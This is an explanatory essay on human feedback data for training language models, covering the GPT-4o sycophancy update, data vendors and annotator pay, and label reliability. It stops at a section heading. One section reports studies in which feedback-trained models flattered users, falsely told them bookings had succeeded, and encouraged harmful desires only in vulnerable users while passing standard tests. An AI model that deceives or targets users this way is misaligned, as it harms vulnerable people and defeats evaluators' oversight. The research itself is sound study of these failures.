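The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the problem worse.

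OpenAI hasn't published the weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward model scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs-based reward scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the frank answer wins by 0.7. If they are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.2 with the same scores.

OpenAI's tests didn't catch the problem before release. Its automatic evaluations mostly looked good, but none of the checks it required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead. Such trials measure things like thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and choices between answers, so a model that had learned to get good ratings by flattering people would do well in them.

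OpenAI now treats problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the trial results are good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its shorter statement about the same update, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. But Han and colleagues warn that long-term outcomes, such as whether a user keeps coming back, are much harder for a reward model to predict.

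OpenAI's account is good evidence that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can contribute to sycophancy, but it doesn't show how much they contributed in this case. The company called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a test with the thumbs-based reward removed. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations can sometimes make sycophancy worse.

### Models that learn whom to manipulate

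Some months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had studied what could go wrong in a more extreme case. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on good-or-bad reactions from simulated users in four settings:

- **Therapy.** Users wanted support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs, and liked answers that gave it. The model learned to encourage them.
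- **Booking.** A booking failed, but users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and gave better feedback later if they did. The model learned to leave out the risks.
- **Politics.** Users liked agreement. The model learned to agree with even extreme views.

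In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of the users easy to influence, with descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users and encouraged their harmful desires, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model, probably because nothing in the tests resembled the vulnerable users.

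Adding ordinary safety data, even as 75% of the training examples, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, but it made the model look better on the standard tests. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but more often steered users away from booking at all, a subtler problem.

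Paid annotators are less exposed to this kind of targeting. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Anthropic's early crowdworkers were one exception, because they chatted with the model themselves and could reveal a good deal about themselves.

Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected problems, and they call the advice setting unrealistic. Language models also simulated all the users. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training on feedback can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often this happens in real products.

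A later study of real users, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead them to act against their values. In one example, Claude might confirm that someone was persecuting the user. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type, potential distortion of beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. People who rate conversations may not be typical users, and the study doesn't show that training on these ratings caused the behaviour. But it does show that a developer who relied on the ratings would reward some of the behaviour that most needs fixing.

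*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. Sycophantic answers also made people trust the model more, so a thumbs-up can reflect trust that came from flattery.

Users' reactions are probably not the main source of sycophancy in every model. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models, using three benchmarks. After supervised fine-tuning but before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. This doesn't rule out OpenAI's explanation, because the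 study covers published training recipes and not a reward built from ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But it suggests that a developer who stopped using those ratings could still end up with a sycophantic model, and would need to check the reference examples too.

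## Who supplies the data, and on what terms?

Users react to answers for free, but a developer that wants written answers, comparisons or expert grading usually has to pay for them. Some research teams have hired people directly through freelancing sites. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta have bought from data vendors, the largest of which now have yearly sales of more than a billion dollars.

### What a vendor does that a platform doesn't

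Suppose a developer wants 5,000 comparisons of answers to tax questions. It can post the task on a crowdwork platform such as Mechanical Turk, offer a price per comparison and wait for registered workers to accept. The platform handles accounts and payments, and lets the developer restrict the task to workers who meet certain conditions. The developer itself has to work out which workers know about tax, teach them what to look for, answer their questions, and find and reject careless work.

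A data vendor sells the finished comparisons. It recruits people with tax experience, tests them, trains them on the developer's instructions and assigns the work. Before delivery, it checks the work, including for signs that people rushed or cheated. The developer still has to say what it wants and check what arrives, but a small research team no longer has to supervise hundreds of people.

A developer that buys data through a vendor may see only the total bill, not what each worker earns. It would know this if it posted the task itself, because it would set the price. It may also lose the close contact with annotators that OpenAI's researchers had when they made InstructGPT.

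| Kind of supplier | Examples | Where the workers come from | Who manages and checks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed vendor | Scale AI, through its site Outlier; Surge AI, through DataAnnotation | Contractors who sign up on the vendor's own site | Mostly the vendor |
| Expert marketplace | Mercor, Handshake, micro1 | Professionals and academics matched to particular projects | The marketplace and the customer, in varying proportions |
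| Open platform | Mechanical Turk, Prolific | Registered workers who choose from posted tasks | Whoever posts the task |
| Outsourcing firm | Sama | Staff in the firm's own offices | The firm's supervisors |

Prolific is mainly a place for researchers to find people for surveys and experiments. That makes it useful when a developer wants the opinions of ordinary people who haven't been trained for the task. PRISM, the public dataset with the question about South Africa's president, recruited its participants there.

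The categories overlap, and one supplier may hire through another. *Who's making the most money in AI?* describes how Brendan Foody, then 19, started Mercor in 2023 with two friends from high school. Mercor was a staffing agency that used language models to read résumés and conduct interviews, and it helped startups hire software engineers overseas. In early 2024 Scale AI asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers, and Mercor later became one of Scale's main competitors.

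The names can also hide who is behind the work. Critics have accused Remotasks, an older Scale site that focuses on images and self-driving cars, of obscuring its connection to Scale. There may be two companies between workers and the model they are helping to train, and workers often don't know which developer will use their answers.

### Scale AI after Meta's investment

Scale AI, founded in 2016, became known for organising large numbers of contractors to label text and images. Metz writes in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025) that Scale AI gradually added better-paid people with doctorates, nursing degrees and other advanced qualifications as its customers' models improved. Google, Meta and OpenAI all bought from it.

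In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale for a 49% non-voting stake, though some early reports put the price at $14.8 billion. At either price, the whole company was worth around $30 billion, about twice its valuation in a 2024 funding round. Scale remained a separate company, but Meta hired its founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, for a new unit working on "superintelligence".

Scale's other customers now had to consider whether Meta might learn about their plans. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that Google, a Meta rival, intended to stop using Scale. Within days, OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out its work with Scale.

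The Meta deal may not have been the main reason for OpenAI's decision. A spokesperson told Metz that OpenAI had already been reducing its use of Scale, which supplied only a small fraction of its data, because it needed more expertise than Scale could provide. Forbes had also reported that the reduction had been under way for months. But just after the deal, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had signalled that the company would keep working with Scale, saying it didn't want to "ice the ecosystem" because of acquisitions. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI was already buying less and the deal made it stop sooner.

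Scale replied that its customer base remained strong and that it was committed to protecting customers' data. But in July 2025 it laid off staff, blamed overhiring and market changes, and said it wasn't profitable.

A year later, Scale AI (2026) announced that Francis deSouza, previously chief operating officer of Google Cloud, would become chief executive on August 10, replacing Jason Droege, who had been interim chief executive since Wang left. The announcement describes Scale's two core businesses as supplying data for leading models and building applications that run on them. It names the oil company BP and the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, as new customers, and quotes Wang as chairman of Scale's board. A competitor of Meta might reasonably object more to Wang's chairmanship than to Meta's non-voting shareholding.

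Scale expects its applications business to overtake its data business within 18 months, according to Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO*. Data sales aren't necessarily falling, since Scale says both businesses are gaining customers, and deSouza told Axios that the need for data labelling will keep growing. Scale gave no revenue figures for either business, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change comes from growth in applications and how much from customers who left.

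### Surge AI's growth without investors

Surge AI gained some of the customers that Scale lost. Edwin Chen, a former engineer at Google and Meta, founded it in 2020 and funded its growth from the company's revenue. Before language models became popular, it worked on search, recommendations and content moderation, and it helped OpenAI build GSM8K, a well-known set of school maths problems.

SiliconANGLE's *Data labeling startup Surge AI reportedly seeking $1B in first capital raise* (2025) relays a Reuters report that Surge had passed $1 billion in annual revenue and was profitable. Other accounts put its 2024 revenue at $1.2 billion, compared with $870 million for Scale. So Surge seems to have been the larger company even before the Meta deal, though it was far less well known. Neither company publishes full accounts, and Reuters relied on anonymous sources.

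Surge had about 110 employees in 2025 and roughly $11 million of revenue for each one. The figure is so high because contractors, whom Surge doesn't count as employees, do most of the work. Reuters reported that Surge had contracted with more than a million of them.

Surge sold itself to investors on its data protection and its broader range of customers. SiliconANGLE also contrasts Surge's highly trained contractors with Scale's mainly low-wage workforce. The contrast is probably overstated, since Scale was recruiting people with doctorates by then. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, was more sceptical about Surge. He suggested that companies that grow without investors often have lower-quality products, but gave no evidence about Surge's data in particular.

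In July 2025 Surge sought up to $1 billion in its first outside funding, at a valuation of $15 billion. Later that month, Bloomberg reported talks at a valuation of $25 billion. Chen still owned about 75% of the company in September.

### Where the money goes at Mercor

More is known about Mercor's finances because reporters obtained documents it had prepared for investors. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* gives gross revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026. This is everything customers paid, including the money Mercor passed on to its contractors.

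About 91% of the revenue, or $559 million, came from companies that make foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Mercor's other customers paid about $55 million. The company has told potential investors that its biggest customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI"数据工厂"，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* ("The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly took in 4.16 billion yuan in half a year, more than in all of last year"; 茄子, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the same report, gives further details. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

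If a developer pays Mercor $600 for an hour of a lawyer's time, these averages suggest that the lawyer gets about $400 and Mercor keeps about $200. That $200 isn't profit, because Mercor pays its staff and other running costs out of it. The split may also vary a good deal between projects.

By the same averages, if a developer pays $10 for a comparison, the annotator gets about $6.67, which is ten minutes' pay at $40 an hour. If a comparison needs more than ten minutes, the developer has to pay more, or the annotator has to rush or accept a lower hourly rate.

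Mercor expects its margin to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030, as it grows and changes what it sells. A company can raise its margin without cutting anyone's hourly rate by selling more software and ready-made material. If Mercor still sold only contractors' time, a 56% margin would leave contractors at most 44 cents of each dollar of revenue, down from about 67.

### Why Mercor's revenue figures differ

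Published figures for Mercor range from hundreds of millions of dollars to $3 billion, mostly because they measure different things.

| Period | Amount | What the figure measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | About $361 million | Revenue over the year | Calculated from the growth that The Information reports |
| End of 2025 | $760 million | Annualised revenue | Sacra's estimate |
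| January–June 2026 | $614 million | Revenue over six months | Documents seen by The Information |
| June 2026 | $2 billion | Annualised revenue | The Information, relayed by 茄子 |
| End of October 2026 | $3 billion | Annualised revenue | Sacra's estimate |
| End of 2026 | $2.8 billion | Annualised revenue | Mercor's forecast to investors |

Annualised revenue is what a company would bring in over a year at the rate of a recent period, often a month. For June, $2 billion a year means about $167 million in the month. That is consistent with $614 million for the half-year, an average of about $102 million a month, if sales were growing quickly. But Mercor had not received $2 billion, and a vendor whose customers can end projects at short notice may not keep up that rate for a year.

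One of the discrepancies is a mistake by 茄子. The Information reports a 70% increase for Mercor from the whole of 2025 to the first half of 2026 alone. 茄子 gives 70% as growth over the same period a year earlier, which would make Mercor's growth look much slower than it was.

Sacra, a research firm that estimates private companies' finances, puts Mercor's annualised revenue at the end of October above what Mercor had forecast for December. Mercor may have grown faster than it expected, or Sacra and Mercor may have calculated the figure differently. Mercor's forecast was at least based on its own accounts.

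In November 2026, Foody announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its October 2025 valuation. The new valuation is nearly seven times Sacra's estimate of Mercor's annualised revenue. But if Mercor keeps only a third of that revenue after direct costs, the valuation is about 20 times what it keeps each year.

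Foody also writes that Mercor has more than five million experts in its network "getting paid to train frontier AI models". Two thirds of the revenue for the first half of 2026 is about $409 million, or $82 each for five million people. Most of them must have earned little or nothing in that period, so the size of a vendor's network is a poor guide to how many people can rely on it for an income.

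Mercor depends heavily on a few model developers, any of which could buy less or build its own operation. Mercor told investors that by 2028 it expects to earn more from AI startups and large companies in other industries than from foundation-model makers. It expects the model makers' share of its revenue to fall below a third by 2030. Its fundraising documents list the bank Citi, the investment firm Blue Owl and the financial software company Ramp as customers. Foody says such companies want custom tests and training for models that do their kind of work. In July, Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that builds simulated workplaces for training AI agents.

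Mercor also hopes to sell to Chinese model developers and plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. It would face local competition. The Information's *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* describes a Chinese company valued at $1 billion with only $30 million in orders, so investors seem to expect the market to grow a great deal.

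### What can go wrong for the buyer

A data order can reveal what a developer is working on. If a developer orders 3,000 difficult spreadsheet tasks with a rubric for each, the vendor learns that the developer wants its next model to be better at spreadsheets. The rubrics also show what the developer considers a good answer. A competitor could use this information without seeing the model.

Vendors promise to keep customers' projects separate, but a single vendor often serves several competitors. Mercor, for instance, works for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as newer developers such as Thinking Machines Lab. One security failure could therefore expose the projects of several rivals.

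In late March 2026, Mercor suffered a supply-chain attack through LiteLLM, a widely used package that lets a program work with language models from many companies. Attackers tampered with the package to reach the companies that use it. The attack may have exposed up to four terabytes of Mercor's internal data and contractors' personal information, and it led to several proposed class actions against the company. Contractors can't do much to protect themselves from this kind of breach, since they have to give the vendor personal details before they can work.

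Meta paused its work with Mercor after the breach, as Wired reported, and had not resumed it by late July. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, writes that Mercor lost Meta's business because of the breach, but Meta has only paused the work and could return. The breach seems to have done limited damage to Mercor's overall sales, since annualised revenue reached $2 billion in June, less than three months after the attack. Other developers apparently decided that they still needed the data, or that changing vendors wouldn't make them much safer.

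Late delivery is a more ordinary problem. Suppose a vendor promises 50 chemists but has found only 20 when the project begins. The developer can wait, even though its researchers and computing time are already booked, or train on whatever data has arrived. Waiting is especially bad for comparisons, which go out of date as the model changes.

A developer can take even longer to notice poor data. It can check spelling, missing fields and obvious mistakes on delivery, but it may not know whether the comparisons are useful until it has trained a model on them. When Meta trained Llama 2, some vendors' examples produced much better models than others', which suggests that a small trial order from each vendor is worth the money. A developer can also split an order between vendors and compare the results on the same test items, but more companies then learn what it is planning.

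The contract may also restrict publication of the data or let the vendor sell similar material to others. Mercor's website advertises "off-the-shelf data", and a developer that buys such data has to assume that its competitors can buy it too. A developer can ask for exclusive use of data made to order, but exclusive data is harder for outside researchers to examine.

Vendors sometimes allow publication. NVIDIA, for example, openly released *HelpSteer3-Preference*, whose annotators were supplied by Scale AI and Translated. Before collection starts, a researcher who wants to publish should agree on this with the vendor and get any permission needed from the users who wrote the prompts. For leading developers, secrecy is probably a larger obstacle than vendor terms, since rivals could learn from a published dataset how those developers want their models to behave.

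### What the workers earn

Pay depends on what people know, where they live and how the supplier hires them. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026 for work that involved no client. Koebler's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026) says that Kenyan data labellers often earn a few dollars a day.

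| Work | Pay | What kind of figure it is |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys teaching and grading models | $400 an hour | Advertised rate, October 2026 |
| Labelling toxic text for OpenAI at Sama in Kenya | Less than $2 an hour | Time magazine's investigation, January 2023 |
| Moderating content at Sama in Kenya | $1.46 to $3.74 an hour | Former moderators' allegations, 2023 |
| Kenyan data labelling more generally | Often a few dollars a day | Koebler's reporting, March 2026 |
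| Some Remotasks jobs in the Philippines | Less than one cent a task | Pay after Remotasks expanded to India and Venezuela |

An attorney at the advertised rate would earn in one hour what a moderator on the highest alleged Sama rate earned in 107 hours. The jobs differ, though, because moderators review posts for a social network, while the attorney needs a law degree and could probably earn good pay practicing law instead.

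The Kenyan figures don't quite match either. Eight hours at the alleged Sama rates would pay between $12 and $30, which is more than a few dollars. One likely reason is that Sama's office staff had fixed shifts, whereas people who label data on a platform are paid only when there are tasks. Hourly rates can therefore be misleading if you don't know how many hours of paid work are available. A contractor who works ten hours at $40 an hour and spends another five on unpaid tests and waiting for tasks actually earns $26.67 an hour.

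Low pay for simple tasks also reflects competition between countries. On Remotasks, rates for some tasks in the Philippines collapsed when people in poorer or more troubled economies could take the same work. Late payments were reportedly common, and some workers received only a few percent of what they had expected. In 2022, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found that Remotasks met the minimum standard on only one of ten measures of fair work. Specialists have more bargaining power because they are much harder to replace, at least until models can do what the specialists are teaching them.

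Sama's replies to such criticism concern only its own employees. In Citizen Digital's *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees*, a company representative said in April 2026 that its teams received living wages, full medical benefits and on-site counselling from licensed practitioners. The fair-work project that had scored Remotasks gave Sama five points out of ten in an independent assessment in 2023.

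Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, questions Sama's older claim that its workers' incomes rose fourfold after four years. Sama had also said that it wanted workers to move on to other jobs within two years. If they did, most of the increase would depend on what they earned elsewhere, and whether it lasted would depend on the jobs available to them.

### Control without employment

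Most vendors treat annotators as independent contractors. This suits some people, particularly professionals who want a few hours of extra work. It also means the vendor usually doesn't have to provide guaranteed hours, sick pay or notice when a project ends.

Vendors still have reasons to control how contractors work. Customers who pay by the hour want to know that people were really working, so some employers use monitoring software. Upwork's time tracker, for example, takes a screenshot about every ten minutes and counts keystrokes and mouse clicks. These records can expose someone who leaves the timer running over lunch, but they can also make an annotator look idle for spending 15 minutes reading a contract without touching the keyboard, even though the task may require it.

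On some jobs, software takes the place of a supervisor. Michael Geoffrey Asia, now secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, told Koebler that hespent eight hours a day labelling pornography frame by frame. Asia then worked a second job writing messages for AI "companions", in which an algorithm assigned the next persona to adopt. After months of this, Asia developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. The association wants better pay and mental health care and an end to "draconian" non-disclosure agreements, which can stop workers from describing their conditions to anyone outside the project.

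Contractors can also lose their income suddenly. In early 2024 Remotasks stopped operating in Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and several other countries, citing administrative and operational reasons. Contractors there could not keep their accounts, however good their work had been. Vendors have little incentive to keep contractors on between projects, because their customers order data in bursts.

In the United States, several lawsuits argue that vendors' contractors are really employees. The distinction matters because employees have rights to a minimum wage and overtime that independent contractors lack. California generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can show all three of the following, though the law has many exceptions:

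- the worker is free from the company's control
- the work is outside the company's usual business
- the worker has an independent business or trade of the same kind

A data vendor could have trouble meeting the second condition if a court decides that its usual business is producing data. Under the first condition, detailed instructions, compulsory training and close monitoring are evidence of control, but they can also make annotations more consistent. A vendor that wants its workers to remain independent contractors therefore has a legal reason to manage them less closely, which could reduce the quality of the data.

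A former worker sued Scale in December 2024, alleging wage theft and misclassification, and another filed a similar suit a month later. Several contractors also sued in January 2025 over psychological harm from disturbing content. In May, Gazetteer SF, a San Francisco news site, reported another wage suit against Scale and its contracting firm, HireArt, by a worker who had started as a contractor and later become an employee. On the day that suit was filed, the US Department of Labor dropped an investigation of Scale that had begun under President Biden.

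Surge faces a proposed class action, filed in California in May 2025, alleging that it misclassified annotators as contractors. No ruling or settlement had become public by November 2026. If courts rule against the vendors, the price of human data could rise, because vendors would have to pay for time and benefits that contractors now cover themselves.

### The Kenyan cases and the end of Sama

Sama's workers in Kenya were employees, and their lawsuits raise the separate question of whether the company that buys the work is responsible for the people who do it. Many of these cases concern content moderation, in which people review reported posts and decide whether to remove them. Moderation doesn't produce preference data, but Sama did both kinds of work in the same Nairobi office, often for the same customers.

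Leila Janah founded Sama in 2008 as a non-profit to give people in poor countries small digital jobs. It became a for-profit business in 2019. According to Tech-ish, a technology site, Sama began labelling data for Meta in 2017, and by 2019 its Nairobi office was also moderating Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp content for all of Africa.

Sama dismissed Daniel Motaung, a moderator, in 2019 after an attempt to organise a strike and a union, and he sued Sama and Meta in 2022. His allegations included misleading recruitment, inadequate protection from trauma and union-busting. Sama denied wrongdoing and said that it was transparent when hiring. In another case, brought by 184 former moderators, Kenya's employment court postponed its ruling again in February 2026, and the case was still pending in April.

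Sama's work for OpenAI was closer to model training. Its staff read and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and other harmful material so that OpenAI could train a system to detect it. One worker told Time about having recurring visions after reading a particularly disturbing passage. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, records that workers complained of low pay and poor psychological support, though Sama disputed parts of their accounts. The contract ended early, and some workers later asked Kenya's parliament for stronger legal protection.

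Sama stopped moderating content in 2023 and concentrated on labelling data, with Meta still a major customer. The Guardian reported that year that Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, regretted taking on moderation work for Facebook.

In early 2026, Sama workers said that while reviewing recordings from Meta's smart glasses, they had seen people having sex or using the bathroom, as well as bank cards and other private details. Some of the people apparently didn't know they were being recorded. Meta said that users consent to human review, which helps it improve its products, but it paused the work and then ended its contract with Sama. HapaKenya (2026) reports that the office of Kenya's data protection commissioner opened an investigation on its own initiative.

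TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reports that 1,108 people, most of them working on the cancelled Meta project, received redundancy notices in April for layoffs due to take effect later that month. Meta said it had ended the relationship because Sama didn't meet its standards, while Sama blamed changes in its client's programmes. Kenyan law gave the employees a formal notice period, which contractors on a platform would not have had, but they still had only weeks to find other work.

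More claims followed. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* describes a suit against Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings, or 120 million for each person. One of the moderators accuses the companies of intimidating workers and dismissing those who didn't comply. Nabiswa's *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* reports that more than 100 former workers are seeking accountability for conditions they call exploitative. These groups may overlap, so adding their numbers would not give a reliable total.

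Perrigo (2026) reported on November 9 that Sama, a former contractor for Meta and OpenAI, was winding down and selling its assets. In a letter to creditors, which was Perrigo's source, Sama blamed lawsuits. Losing Meta's contract probably contributed too, since most of the people Sama laid off in April had worked on it.

A week later, the campaign group The Oversight Lab called for compensation for the workers, investigations of the companies and stricter regulation of outsourcing. Ngugi (2026) explains in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that the legal dispute will test whether Meta can avoid responsibility for the moderators because it never formally employed them. Because Sama is in liquidation, the former moderators may have to compete with its other creditors for whatever money is left if the courts hold only Sama responsible.

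## How reliable are the labels?

Developers that buy comparisons usually have no correct answers to check them against, so they commonly give the same pairs to several annotators and count how often the annotators agree.

### Raw agreement and agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same judgement. Two people who toss coins to choose between two answers will agree half the time, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

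κ = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two annotators would match if each assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they do now. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If both annotators choose the first answer half the time, chance agreement is 50%, so raw agreement of 73% gives a kappa of 0.46. Krippendorff's alpha and Fleiss' kappa extend the idea to more than two annotators, and weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

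Correcting for chance agreement, as kappa does, can drastically lower an agreement score. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark about when an assistant should use a person's known preferences, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test situations. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. Their raw agreement was 99.5%, but their kappa was 0, because an annotator who accepted everything without reading it would have matched just as often. Both may have been right about the 199 pairs they accepted, but the figures don't show whether they would have spotted the same bad ones.

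### How often annotators agree

InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The held-out group, who had produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time, even though they had not taken the screening test. These rates are close to the 73% agreement among researchers in OpenAI's earlier summarising project, and Ouyang and colleagues call them quite high. The reward model predicted its training annotators' choices 72.4% of the time, about as often as another annotator would. For annotators whose data it had not seen, the figure was 69.6%.

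Newer studies report a wide range. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), people compared answers from six models. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) covers research ideas written by AI systems, and *AttuneBench* (2026) covers emotional conversations. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) covers long research reports, and three experts judged each pair.

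| What people compared | Agreement | Where they disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from six models, November 2026 | Alpha 0.47 | 63% of disagreements set a tie against a choice |
| Research ideas, October 2026 | 44% raw | Annotators chose opposite sides on only 10% of items |
| Emotional conversations, May 2026 | 57.6% raw, kappa from −0.02 to 0.23 | Two of the three annotators matched only 49% of the time |
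| Research reports, February 2026 | 71.4% raw, kappa 0.43 | More on the arts (0.35) than on law (0.50) |

The 44% is less alarming than it looks, because a conflict between "tie" and "A is better" is much milder than one between A and B. When both annotators in the November study picked a side, their average kappa was 0.68. The study had dropped one of its six annotators, who agreed with the others less than they agreed among themselves, so its figures slightly overstate agreement.

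People don't always agree with themselves either. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people judge answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, so they didn't have to guess what the user wanted. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer 68% of the time. This was 74% when they had first called the answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Only 75 pairs were repeated, so the 68% could be off by about 11 points either way. Some people may also have switched to a tie rather than to the other answer.

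### What 73% agreement says about accuracy

Suppose every pair has one right answer, every annotator finds it with the same probability p, and their mistakes are independent. Two annotators then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

With p at 0.84, this gives 0.706 + 0.026, or 73%. InstructGPT's agreement rate would therefore mean that each annotator got about one label in six wrong. When two annotators agreed, they would be right more than 96% of the time.

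But real pairs vary in difficulty. If 46% of pairs are so obvious that everyone gets them right, and annotators guess on the other 54%, two annotators still agree 73% of the time (46% plus half of 54%), but each is right only 73% of the time.

Annotators' mistakes are often correlated. Two annotators who both assume that a longer answer must be better will agree when they are both wrong, so their agreement overstates their accuracy. Some pairs also have no single right answer because annotators want different things, so disagreement about those pairs isn't an error.

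These assumptions affect how good a reward model can be. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats its experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper limit for any model trained on their labels. That is correct if the experts disagree only on pairs where they are guessing. But if their mistakes are independent and spread evenly, each expert is right 83% of the time, so a model that was always right would match an expert's labels 83% of the time. A reward model can in principle be more accurate than the people who labeled its training data, because their independent mistakes partly cancel out.

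### What random errors do to a reward model

If 90% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, but random mistakes reverse 20% of all labels, A wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%, of the recorded comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that A is preferred, so the mistakes reduce it from log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, to log(0.74/0.26), or 1.05.

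| Labels reversed at random | Recorded preference for A | Fitted score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

A still scores higher than B until the labels are pure noise. With plenty of labels, random errors shrink the gaps between scores but keep the order. Smaller gaps give more relative weight to the penalty for moving away from the starting model during reinforcement learning, so the assistant learns less from the same comparisons. With few labels, errors can also reverse the order. If three annotators judge this pair, reversing a fifth of the labels raises the chance that most of them choose B from 3% to 17%.

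An annotator who clicks at random picks the right answer half the time, so random clickers would have to supply 40% of the labels to reverse a fifth of them.

Experiments with deliberately reversed labels broadly match this arithmetic. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models of up to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets. With 30% of labels reversed, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy, and their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. A model that had been right 65% of the time and kept 79% of that accuracy would be right 51% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

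*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found a smaller drop with NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data. Randomising 25% of the labels reduced a reward model's score on RewardBench from 0.843 to 0.804. Randomising all of them lowered it to 0.532, close to chance.

However, wrong labels can do considerable damage to a reward model while barely lowering its accuracy. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed labels in Anthropic's public comparisons and trained two reward models on the result. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily miss. But reversing 16% halved the smaller model's average score gap, and reversing 33% halved the larger model's.

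Wu then used reward models trained on different amounts of noise to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each prompt, and judged the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. More noise led to worse picks, and at 50% noise they were no better than random. Yet every reward model, including the one trained on pure noise, gave its own picks higher scores as the number of answers grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would miss the problem.

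Which labels are wrong also matters. When Wu reversed the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the signal nearly disappeared. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This is a harsh test, because annotators who guess on close pairs still get about half of them right, but people do make most of their mistakes on close pairs.

DPO seems more sensitive to wrong labels than these results for separate reward models suggest. In *ROPO* (2024), making 20% of the labels wrong lowered the win rate of a DPO-trained model by 14.4%, compared with at most 2.4% for a method designed to tolerate noise.

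### Where the errors come from

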